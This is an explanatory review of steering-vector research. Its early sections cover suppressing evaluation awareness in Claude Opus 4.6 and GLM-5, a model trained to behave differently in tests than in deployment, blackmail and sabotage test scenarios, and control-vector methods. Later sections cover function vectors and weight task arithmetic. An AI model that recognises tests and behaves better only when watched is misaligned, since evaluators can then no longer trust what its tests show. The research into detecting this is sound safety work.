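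In conversations that another model conducted to provoke misconduct, suppressing the Testing vs. Conversation vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from a developer. Anthropic infers that the model may be somewhat easier to misuse in real deployment than the tests suggest. Another possible explanation it gives is that the model detects misuse partly by checking whether it is being tested. The model would then make the same check in real use, and suppressing it would create a weakness that users never encounter.

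Misconduct by Opus 4.6 stayed near zero with every steering vector tested, in scenarios that gave it a chance to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or commit blackmail. Steering also didn't change its scores on two biology tasks, so Anthropic found no sign that the model was hiding its abilities on those tasks.

Steering almost eliminated written remarks about tests in the blackmail scenario, but the model may still have been aware that it was being evaluated. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each answer and used an activation oracle, a model that describes activations in words, to look for signs of this awareness. The oracle found them in a fairly large share of the answers. That share may be too high, because an answer counted if the description of even one token showed awareness. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness at 2 per cent of tokens, and these errors were independent,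 it would flag about 64 per cent of answers from a model with no evaluation awareness. If the awareness was real, the near-zero blackmail rate is weak evidence of how the model would behave without it.

### A model whose deployment behaviour is known

Nobody knows how Claude would behave if it were certain that a situation was real, so Anthropic had nothing to compare its steered results with. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, solved this by training a model to behave in ways they had chosen. It was meant to write Python code with type hints in tests and without them in deployment. Type hints are optional notes on what kind of data a function expects.

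The researchers trained the model in two steps. They first continued its pretraining on documents about the model. Some of these said that it uses type hints in tests but not in deployment, and others said that a certain cue always means it is in a test. They then reinforced the habit with expert iteration, in which a model generates many answers and is then trained on the ones that show the desired behaviour. The resulting model wrote type hints more often in test settings than in deployment.

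Steering against evaluation awareness made this model behave in tests as it would in deployment. Hua and colleagues had computed the vector from the original model, before this training. It therefore could not have contained the link between tests and type hints that the training introduced, which a vector from the finished model might have contained. Evaluators of a real model would also have to work without knowing in advance which behaviour it might be hiding.

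This is the most direct evidence that the method can recover deployment behaviour. But the behaviour was a harmless coding habit that the researchers had deliberately tied to one recognisable cue. A commercial model may use many cues at once, and its evaluation awareness may be linked to its judgement of what is harmful, as Anthropic suspects for Opus 4.6.

### An unrelated vector with the same effect

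GLM-5 is a large open-weight model from 2026, so outside researchers can steer it. In *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*, a UK AISI team led by Joseph Bloom tested it in the blackmail scenario using Anthropic's procedure, steering all layers at once. Some control vectors changed the blackmail rate as much as the intended vectors did, according to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post.

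One of the controls was a vector built from two sentences about a woman placing a book on the top or the bottom shelf. Smith reports that steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led to no blackmail and many remarks that the scene was a test. A vector built from contrasting evaluation prompts, using the method of Hua and colleagues, had an effect of similar size.

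If Smith's account is accurate, general damage to the model can't explain the result, because damage should change the behaviour in the same direction whether the vector is added or subtracted. The book vector seems to have overlapped with something in the model that affects whether it commits blackmail. The vector for evaluation awareness could overlap with the same thing, and would then change the blackmail rate even if awareness itself had no effect on it. Smith also describes effects that did not grow steadily with steering strength, so the conclusion could depend on the strength an evaluator chooses.

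The team reportedly still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming, but wants more work before anyone relies on them. The findings on Claude and GLM-5 don't contradict each other. In Anthropic's tests, the unrelated vectors had little effect, and the blackmail rate of Opus 4.6 stayed near zero with every vector, so there was no difference to explain. Smith suggests that developers should rely less on unrelated controls because they are not neutral. That seems the wrong lesson, because when a control works as well as the intended vector, it shows evaluators that the effect may not be specific, which they would not otherwise have known.

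### What a control vector has to match

A control should disturb the model as much as the intended vector does, in the same layers and at the same tokens, but lack its meaning. Researchers usually give both vectors the same length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) argue in *SteerCheck* that matching length is not enough, because a model is more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

They match the vectors by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which measures how far steering changes the model's next-token probabilities, here on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour. For a small vector $v$ with strength $c$, this is approximately

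$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is in each direction. Suppose $v^\top F v$ is 4 for the intended vector and 1 for the control, and both have length 1. At equal strength, the intended vector disturbs the model four times as much. To bring both to a divergence of 0.1, researchers would need a strength of 0.22 for the intended vector and 0.45 for the control.

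Luo and colleagues applied this to a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, which they built by averaging over contrast pairs as Panickssery and colleagues had. It raised the logit difference in favour of the desired answer by 4.23 on average. They compared it with 960 control directions, 320 of each of three kinds:

- completely random directions;
- random directions within the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most;
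- directions built from the same contrast pairs, but with the sign of each pair's difference chosen at random before averaging.

The completely random directions still produced 26.5 per cent of the real vector's effect on average. If the effect were proportional to the vector, the random directions' effects would average zero, because each direction is as likely as its opposite. Some of the change therefore seems to come from the disturbance itself, whatever its direction. But none of the 320 random directions matched the real vector's effect, and neither did any from the eight-dimensional subspace.

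Four of the 320 directions with random signs had a larger effect than the real vector, so the real vector failed the strict test Luo and colleagues had set in advance. But a direction with random signs can still closely resemble the real vector. For example, the differences $(4,1)$, $(4,-1)$, $(4,1)$ and $(4,-1)$ have a mean of $(4,0)$. Reversing the first changes the mean to $(2,-0.5)$, which is shorter but has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original. Once the researchers scale it up to the same divergence, it is almost the same vector. In Qwen, a quarter of the directions with random signs had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four with larger effects were all above 0.8.

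A control's effect depended strongly on its cosine similarity to the intended vector. The table groups all 960 controls by this similarity and gives each group's average effect as a share of the intended vector's effect.

| Cosine similarity with the real vector | Share of its effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

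A direction with a similarity of only 0.3 produced almost three quarters of the effect. Random directions nearly always have a similarity close to zero, so beating them shows that a direction matters, but not that it is exactly the right one. If the same holds for evaluation awareness, even a modest overlap between the book vector and the awareness vector could explain much of the GLM-5 result. Researchers can measure that overlap without running the model again, by computing the cosine similarity of the two vectors. However, the table comes from one behaviour in one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues say their most important open question is whether it generalises.

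The number of controls also matters, because a test that ranks the intended vector among $B$ controls can't give a p-value below $1/(B+1)$. With ten controls, as in Anthropic's experiments on Sonnet 4.5, the minimum is about 0.09, even if the intended vector ranks first. Luo and colleagues needed about 300 controls of each kind for their stricter threshold.

Evaluators also have to check that steering leaves the model's abilities intact. The UK AISI team tracked GLM-5's scores in mathematics and function calling. In its Sonnet 4.5 experiments, Anthropic used a classifier to remove garbled answers. That filter would not catch a model that still writes fluently but reasons less carefully.

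SteerCheck also tests whether a vector does what its name suggests. Luo and colleagues gave two models a pair of prompts about each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. A vector against sycophancy should make the model correct the user who is wrong and still agree with the user who is right. They scored each model in two ways, and steering improved all four scores when the user was wrong. But three of the scores got worse when the user was right, as if the vector mainly made the model contradict people.

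Tests of evaluation awareness could use the same idea. In Sonnet 4.5's longer test conversations, suppressing evaluation awareness mostly made the model go along with harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. Evaluators could check whether the steering vector also makes the model go along with odd but harmless instructions that it would normally question. If so, the vector may increase obedience in general, and the extra misconduct would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

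### Can a model tell that it is being steered?

Steered evaluations usually assume that the model doesn't notice the vector. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this assumption in 2025 with a method called concept injection. He added a concept's vector to a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Claude sometimes reported the injection and named the concept, but *Steering Awareness* (2025) notes that it did so unreliably.

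When a steered model correctly reports that it notices something unusual, this is only weak evidence that it detected the steering, because adding a vector could make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Correctly naming the concept isn't conclusive either, since a vector for "ocean" makes a model more likely to write about the ocean anyway. Checking that the model says "no" without steering doesn't rule out the suspected bias toward "yes", which would appear only when the vector is active. A better control keeps the vector active and asks unrelated questions to which the answer is clearly "no". If the model starts answering "yes" to those too, its reports are not good evidence that it detected the steering.

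*Steering Awareness* went further than Lindsey by training models to report steering. The trained models never reported steering on unsteered inputs, and they recognised new vectors only if these pointed in similar directions to the training vectors. This limits their use as detectors, but it is also evidence against the simplest form of the "yes" objection. A model that answered "yes" to every disturbance would have reported the dissimilar vectors too. Detecting a vector did not help the models resist it.

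Commercial models normally run without steering vectors, so a model that notices one has good reason to think it is being tested. Suppressing the direction for evaluation awareness could therefore give the model a new clue that it is being evaluated. Detection didn't make models resist steering in these experiments, so the vector might still work, depending on whether it also suppressed the conclusion the model drew from the new clue. Untrained models detect steering unreliably, which suggests that this is not yet a large source of error. Evaluators can check for it by searching steered answers for remarks about interference as well as remarks about tests.

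Models are recognising tests more often, and these vectors are meant to suppress that recognition. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely separate tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

Evaluators can also remove the clues from the test instead of changing the model's activations. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Deleting instructions that asked the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. Such changes avoid the side effects of a steering vector, but they also alter the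 task. A model may behave differently without those instructions for reasons unrelated to its awareness of being tested.

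## What are in-context task vectors and function vectors?

A vector for sycophancy or evaluation awareness shifts a model's general behaviour. Other vectors make a model perform a specific task, such as naming the opposite of a word. A capable model completes the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, clean:" with "dirty". The prompt never mentions opposites, so the model has to infer the rule from the two examples and apply it to "clean". If it does this in two steps, some activation between them should contain the rule, and researchers should be able to copy that activation into another run.

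### Copying the rule into a new prompt

Hendel and colleagues write the two steps as

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\,\theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S),$$

where $T$ is the model, $S$ the examples and $x$ the query, here "clean". The function $\mathcal{A}$ turns the examples into a vector $\theta$, and $f$ applies the rule in $\theta$ to the query. An ordinary run doesn't keep these steps apart. While the rule is forming at the last colon, attention heads there can already use the query, and later they can still go back to the examples. Hendel and colleagues therefore used two runs.

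1. They run the model on the examples with a different query, such as "hot: cold, big: small, early:", and store the residual stream at the last colon after layer $L$. The stored vector can't contain the answer for "clean", because "clean" wasn't in the prompt.
2. They run the model on "clean:" alone and overwrite the residual stream at the colon, at the same layer, with the stored vector. The remaining layers never have access to the examples.

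They tried every layer and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of questions, which was always an intermediate layer. The tests covered 18 tasks with one-token answers and seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Without examples or a vector, the models' average accuracy was only 10 to 20 per cent, so most of the accuracy that the vector restored was due to the vector. The average conceals large differences between tasks, as these results for LLaMA-13B show:

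| Task | No examples | Task vector | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Antonyms | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| First item of a list | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector counts as successfully formed only if its accuracy is close to the accuracy with examples and higher than the accuracy without them. The second condition matters in the last row, where LLaMA-13B usually picks the first item of a list even without examples, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the vector contains the rule.

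Hendel and colleagues also found that the model mostly follows the inserted vector even when the prompt still contains examples of a different task. They gave a model examples that turn verbs into the past tense, but inserted a vector from a prompt that turns verbs into their "-ing" form. The model produced the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. In two similar conflicts, it performed the vector's task 77 and 78 per cent of the time.

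### Finding the heads that carry the task

The residual stream at the last colon contains much besides the rule. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of the model that carry the rule to that position. They tested each attention head separately, because only attention heads move information between positions.

1. For each task, they average a head's output at the last token over 100 prompts with ten correct examples each.
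2. They shuffle the answers among the examples ("hot: small, big: cold"), so that the prompt no longer demonstrates a rule.
3. They run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace the output of that one head with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

The mean of this rise over all shuffled prompts and all tasks is the head's average indirect effect (AIE):

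$$\mathrm{AIE}(a) = \operatorname{mean}_{t}\;\operatorname{mean}_{s}\;\big[P(y\mid s,\; a\to\bar a^{\,t}) - P(y\mid s)\big]$$

The inner mean runs over the shuffled prompts $s$ for task $t$, and the outer mean over the tasks. The correct answer is $y$, and the arrow stands for replacing the head's output $a$ with its average for the task, $\bar a^{\,t}$. Suppose the model gives the correct antonym probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20 on three shuffled prompts, and replacing one head's output raises these to 0.25, 0.15 and 0.25. The increases are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, so the head's mean effect on antonyms is 0.10. If its mean effect on a second task is 0.02, its AIE over the two tasks is 0.06.

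Todd and colleagues kept the heads with the highest AIE. These were 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, most were in the early-middle layers and attended mainly to the answers in the examples. The sum of their average outputs for a task is the function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{a\in\mathcal{H}} \bar a^{\,t}$$

The set of heads $\mathcal{H}$ is the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. Todd and colleagues add the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation.

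| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These tests include only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so the percentages show how much of its few-shot ability the vector recovers. On 34 further tasks without examples, the vector raised accuracy to 46.1 per cent for GPT-J and 74.2 per cent for Llama 2 70B. A simpler vector, the average residual stream at the last token, raised GPT-J's accuracy in the six-task test without examples to only 9.5 per cent, so selecting heads made a large difference.

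The vector works better after shuffled examples than after no examples, probably because shuffled examples still show the format and the kind of word expected as an answer, which leaves less for the vector to supply.

Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues inserted a word into a sentence, added the antonym vector and checked whether the word's antonym appeared in GPT-J's next five tokens. For 'The word "x", means', the vector raised the share of words whose antonym appeared from 1.5 to 55.2 per cent. For "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the share rose from 2.4 to 52.7 per cent, although a synonym would be the correct completion. The English-to-French vector sometimes made GPT-J continue in French after translating the word, so that vector contains more than the one-word task.

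### Why a function vector is more than a word offset

A function vector might work like the offsets between word vectors, where one fixed difference leads from "king" to "queen". Todd and colleagues show that this can't be true for antonyms. If adding $v$ to the vector for "big" gave the vector for "small", then adding $v$ to "small" would have to give "big" again:

$$\text{big} + v = \text{small}, \qquad \text{small} + v = \text{big} \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2v = 0$$

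A single antonym function vector works in both directions, turning "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", so the model must do something with it that depends on the input. Adding the same offset to each word's vector could not do this, because the offset would have to be zero, and "big" and "small" would then be the same vector.

Some function vectors work partly by making suitable words more likely, but this isn't enough to explain them. When Todd and colleagues multiplied the country-to-capital vector directly by the model's output vectors, the top tokens were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". They then built new vectors that favoured the same 100 top tokens as the originals, in the same proportions. The new capital vector reached 58.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.2 per cent for the original, but the new antonym vector reached only 4.8 per cent, compared with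 48.2 per cent.

Function vectors have almost no effect when added in the last layers. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a procedure in later layers rather than performing the task itself. They compare it to a reference to a function in a computer program. On this view, a vector for country capitals needn't contain any capitals, since the model's weights supply them.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

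Before function vectors, the main explanation of in-context learning was induction heads. If a text contains "Angela Merkel" and later "Angela", an induction head at the second "Angela" attends to "Merkel" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning in general, including in large models, not just in literal copying.

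Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared two explanations of in-context learning, induction heads and function vectors, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction by giving the model a random sequence of 50 tokens twice and measuring how much the head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. Their function-vector score was Todd's indirect effect. They then took the top 2 per cent of heads on each score. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. But in most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

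This relationship can mislead researchers who remove heads to study them. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of up to 20 per cent of the heads with averages and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did, which seemed to support the older view. But when they spared the induction heads that also had high function-vector scores, in models with over a billion parameters, removing the rest lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

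The disagreement is partly about what in-context learning means. The 2022 study measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads affect this measure more than function-vector heads do in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrinks in larger models. The older result can therefore hold for long texts in general without holding for learning a task from examples.

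Yin and Steinhardt's comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads. They selected these heads because they raise the probability of correct answers in few-shot prompts, but selected induction heads by their attention pattern on random text, so it would be surprising if function-vector heads mattered less for few-shot accuracy. They reduced this problem by choosing heads on 26 tasks and testing on others. But heads that score high on both measures remain ambiguous, because their contribution could come from either mechanism.

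Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training, but Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed the other way. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (September 2026), Adler, Byers and Crovella use averages of a head's attention and of the values it moves to predict its output for a given prompt. The difference between the actual and predicted output shows how much the head is responding to that particular context. On few-shot prompts, they select the heads with the largest differences, without measuring the heads' effect on the answer, and inject those differences as a function vector.

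Adler and colleagues report that selecting heads this way works about as well as selecting them by indirect effect and needs only a single forward pass. By comparison, Todd's search in GPT-J tests 448 heads on 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks, or about 200,000 patched runs. The result also strengthens the case for function vectors. The selection doesn't use the correct answer, so the heads' ability to transfer a task isn't a consequence of how the researchers chose them.

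### Recognising a task and learning it

A few-shot prompt for classifying film reviews shows the model the possible answers, "positive" and "negative", and which reviews go with which answer. Researchers call using the first piece of information "task recognition" and using the second "task learning". In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for separate attention heads for each.

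They score a head by how its output $a$ relates to the output vectors $u_y$ of the possible answers. For recognition, they project $a$ onto the subspace these vectors span and take the length of the projection, $\lVert \Pi a\rVert$. For learning, they take the average amount by which the head raises the logit of the correct answer $y^*$ above that of a wrong answer $y'$, and divide it by the recognition score:

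$$\mathrm{TR} = \lVert \Pi a\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{TL} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y'\neq y^*}\; a\cdot(u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert \Pi a\rVert}$$

Let the output vectors be $(1,0,0)$ for "positive" and $(0,1,0)$ for "negative", and let "positive" be correct. A head with the output $(3,3,0)$ has a recognition score of about 4.2 but a learning score of 0, because it favours both answers equally over all other words. A head with the output $(1,-1,4)$ has recognition and learning scores of about 1.4 each. Its learning score is higher than the first head's because it favours the correct answer over the wrong one.

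In tests on models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, the two groups of heads overlapped little. Recognition heads moved the residual stream towards the subspace of possible answers, and learning heads turned it within that subspace towards the correct one. Induction heads were mostly recognition heads. The top 10 per cent of induction heads corresponded to roughly the top 20 per cent for recognition, but only to the top 50 per cent for learning. Yang and colleagues argue that models given no examples fail mainly because their activations lie far from the subspace of possible answers, and that this explains why the outputs of recognition heads make good task vectors.

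This seems to give induction heads a larger role than Yin and Steinhardt's experiments did. The difference may come from the tasks. Yang and colleagues mostly used classification, where every possible answer usually appears in the examples, so attending to earlier answers narrows the choice. For antonyms or capitals, the correct answer normally isn't in the prompt, so the model can't copy it.

### How the examples add up

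A function vector averages over many prompts and so can't show what a single example contributes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, a study from May 2026, therefore computed a separate vector for each prompt by summing the outputs of the function-vector heads at its last token. They then blocked attention so that the last token could use only one example and the query, which gave a smaller vector $v_i$ for example $i$. The full vector was close to a weighted sum of these:

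$$v \approx w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n$$

One set of weights was fitted to a whole batch of prompts, so each weight belongs to a position in the prompt rather than to a particular example. In the main tests, on Gemma-2-2B, the weighted sum and the full vector had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925, and the sum explained at least 87.5 per cent of the variance on average.

A close fit is less surprising because vectors from examples of the same task presumably resemble one another. But when Wang and colleagues injected the weighted sum into prompts without examples, it recovered most of the full vector's effect on accuracy. The examples therefore seem to contribute separately to the task vector, though not equally.

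In ordinary prompts, the heads attended most to the last examples. To test whether content also matters, Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two thirds of the examples were ambiguous. For example, "B: B" fits both "write the letter as a capital" and "copy the letter", while "b: B" fits only the first. The heads attended more to the unambiguous examples, even when the researchers blocked attention between examples. So an example's own representation affects how much attention it gets.

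Attention between the examples strengthened the preference. In ordinary prompts of ten examples, it instead spread attention more evenly, away from the latest ones. Wang and colleagues then tested whether the vectors became more accurate because the heads attended to better examples or because each example's contribution changed. Attending to better examples was the more consistent cause, especially in ambiguous prompts.

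### Training a task vector

The methods so far extract a vector from a model's own activations. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), largely the same team that studied recognition heads, instead train the vector in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*. They use gradient descent, as with trained steering vectors, to find the vector that maximizes the probability of correct answers when the prompt contains a query but no examples.

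On average over seven datasets, the trained vector gave higher accuracy than Hendel's and Todd's vectors at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In the early layers, it did at least as well as eight examples in the prompt. It also worked at positions other than the last token. When the prompt already contained examples, the trained vector raised accuracy further, but the extracted vectors did not.

Yang and colleagues also compared their vector with LoRA on film-review sentiment. The vector reached 92.9 per cent accuracy and LoRA 91.6 per cent, although LoRA trained twice as many parameters. To keep the parameter counts similar, they restricted LoRA to rank 1 in a single matrix of the first layer. The comparison shows that a trained vector can work well with few parameters, but developers normally give LoRA far more than it had here.

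Trained vectors also complicate the argument from late layers, because they keep some effect there while Todd's vectors have almost none. Yang and colleagues found that later layers mainly rotated a trained vector towards the output vectors of relevant words if the vector was added early, and mainly stretched it if it was added late. Much of this change was close to linear. An extracted vector could therefore fail in late layers because too few layers remain to rotate it, and not only because it is added too late to trigger a nonlinear procedure. The antonym argument is unaffected, since adding the same offset still can't turn both "big" into "small" and "small" into "big".

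A trained vector is better for accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about in-context learning, because the model may never produce it from examples.

### What one vector cannot do

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an injected task vector acts like a single example blended from all the examples in the original prompt. This fits the weighted sums that Wang and colleagues later measured, and it suggests a limit on what task vectors can do.

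Dong and colleagues derive the limit for a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax. Such a model learns a mapping from examples $(x_i, y_i)$ by building a matrix that is proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$ and multiplying it by the query. If there is only one blended example $(\bar x,\bar y)$, the matrix is

$$W = \bar y\,\bar x^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Wx = (\bar x\cdot x)\,\bar y.$$

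The matrix has rank one, meaning that its output is a multiple of $\bar y$ for every query. Some tasks run both ways, such as switching the case of a letter, where "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". For this task, the matrix would have to turn the vector for "a" into the vector for "A" and back. Both vectors would then be multiples of $\bar y$, which works only if they are identical or exact opposites.

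Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on a real model, Llama-7B, by mixing examples of both directions in one prompt. Each cell gives the accuracy with ten examples, then with the task vector.

| Task | One direction | Reverse | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
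| English to French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |

The vector handled each direction well but lost much of its accuracy when the two were mixed. In the letter task, the model usually found the right letter but not the right case. French is a less clear example, because the model also had trouble with the mixed task when it could use the examples. The two exceptions were copying letters, where the vector scored 0.98 against 1.00 with examples, and antonyms, where it scored 0.73 against 0.83. Dong and colleagues connect these exceptions to the two cases the mathematics allows, identical and opposite vectors.

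The experiment supports the limit better than the derivation does. Taken literally, the derivation would also rule out one-way tasks, because a rank-one matrix can't map "France" to "Paris" and "Japan" to "Tokyo" unless the two capitals' vectors lie on the same line. Yet task vectors do well on capitals, presumably because the model's later layers look up the answer. The same objection applies to antonyms, since the vectors for "cold" and "small" would also have to lie on one line.

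A simpler explanation may be that the extraction fixes the direction of the mapping. Researchers take the vector from a run with a different query. If that query was a lower-case letter, the activation may already contain "answer in upper case", which would be wrong for about half of the new queries. Antonyms would not have this problem, because "give the opposite" is the same instruction for "hot" and "cold".

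Dong and colleagues' remedy is to use more than one vector, replacing the activation at the arrow in every example of a few-shot prompt as well as the one after the query. With four examples in the prompt, Llama-13B's average accuracy on the two-way tasks was 67.2 per cent without a vector, 70.4 with one at the last arrow and 72.5 with one at every arrow.

Most of these experiments use tasks whose answers are a single word or label. Hendel and colleagues caution that more complex tasks, such as solving arithmetic problems, may need more than one vector. Da Silva and colleagues found that even on simple tasks, function vectors work much better in some models than in others.

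## What does adding and subtracting fine-tuned weights achieve?

Researchers have to insert an in-context task vector every time the model runs. A weight task vector $\tau$, the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$, changes the model permanently. Ilharco and colleagues proposed three ways of calculating with such vectors, each with a strength $\lambda$:

| Operation | New weights | Purpose |
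|---|---|---|
| Addition | $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}} + \lambda(\tau_1 + \dots + \tau_n)$ | One model for several tasks |
| Negation | $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}} - \lambda\tau$ | Weakening an ability or habit |
| Analogy | $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}} + \lambda(\tau_C + \tau_B - \tau_A)$ | A new task $D$, where A is to B as C is to D |

All the vectors have to come from the same original model. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, adding vectors from two image models to a third with the same architecture left its accuracy unchanged at 56.7 per cent.

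### Early results for the three operations

Ilharco and colleagues tested addition in 2022 on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with descriptions. They fine-tuned copies of it on eight image tasks, including handwritten digits, traffic signs and satellite photographs, and added the resulting vectors to the original weights. The combined model could do all eight tasks, though less accurately than eight separate models. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) reports a later run of this method, in which the combined model kept 77 to 90 per cent of the separate models' accuracy, depending on the version of CLIP. For T5, a family of text models from Google, the combined model kept 85 to 91 per cent.

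Such percentages overstate the gain, because CLIP classifies many of the images correctly without any fine-tuning. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* reports that four unmodified models of this type averaged about 58 per cent on the tasks. Adding two vectors, each at a quarter of its full strength, raised accuracy on both tasks to about 79 per cent.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model's weights. The share of toxic texts among the model's outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, while its perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead reduced the toxic share only to 1.8 per cent. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that subtracting too strongly can harm general abilities, and that the effects may differ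 between demographic groups.

The amount of harm researchers find depends on which datasets they test. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* subtracted eight image tasks, one at a time, from four models and also tested the models on two general image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

| Strength | Removed task | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
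| 0.5 | −22.0 | −4.2 | −0.6 |
| 1.0 | −30.1 | −13.4 | −1.6 |
| 1.5 | −35.7 | −22.7 | −2.9 |

The usual benchmark for negation requires the model to keep at least 95 per cent of its accuracy on one control task. With ImageNet as the control, models would pass even at a strength of 1.5, although they lose almost a third of their accuracy on CIFAR-100.

The analogy is the most ambitious of the three operations. It carries the "king" and "queen" arithmetic of word vectors over to whole models. Suppose a developer has photographs of dogs and lions and sketches of dogs, but no sketches of lions. The vector for the missing task should then be

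$$\tau_{\text{sketched lions}} \approx \tau_{\text{photographed lions}} - \tau_{\text{photographed dogs}} + \tau_{\text{sketched dogs}}.$$

On tasks of this kind, Ilharco and colleagues found that the analogy improved CLIP's accuracy by 3.4 points on average over the original model.

### When two tasks need the same weight changed

Addition works less well when tasks interfere. If fine-tuning on task A raises a weight by 0.6 and fine-tuning on task B lowers it by 0.4, the sum raises it by 0.2, which suits neither task.

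Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a remedy in three steps. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) gives a formula for the result, which for a single weight amounts to

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta_{\mathrm{pre}} + \lambda\,\operatorname{mean}_{i\in S}\,\hat\tau_i.$$

First, the method sets the small entries of every vector to zero, which gives the trimmed vectors $\hat\tau_i$. Second, it adds up the trimmed entries for each weight and takes the sign of the total. Third, it averages only the entries with that sign, which come from the models in the set $S$. The table shows these steps for three weights.

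| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Task B | −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| Plain sum | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.88 |
| TIES-Merging | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.9 |

The method settles the conflict in favour of the larger change, so the first weight now gets the whole change needed for task A and none of the change for task B. This helps if task B can be performed well without its change to that weight, and Yadav and colleagues found that merged models improved across various settings.

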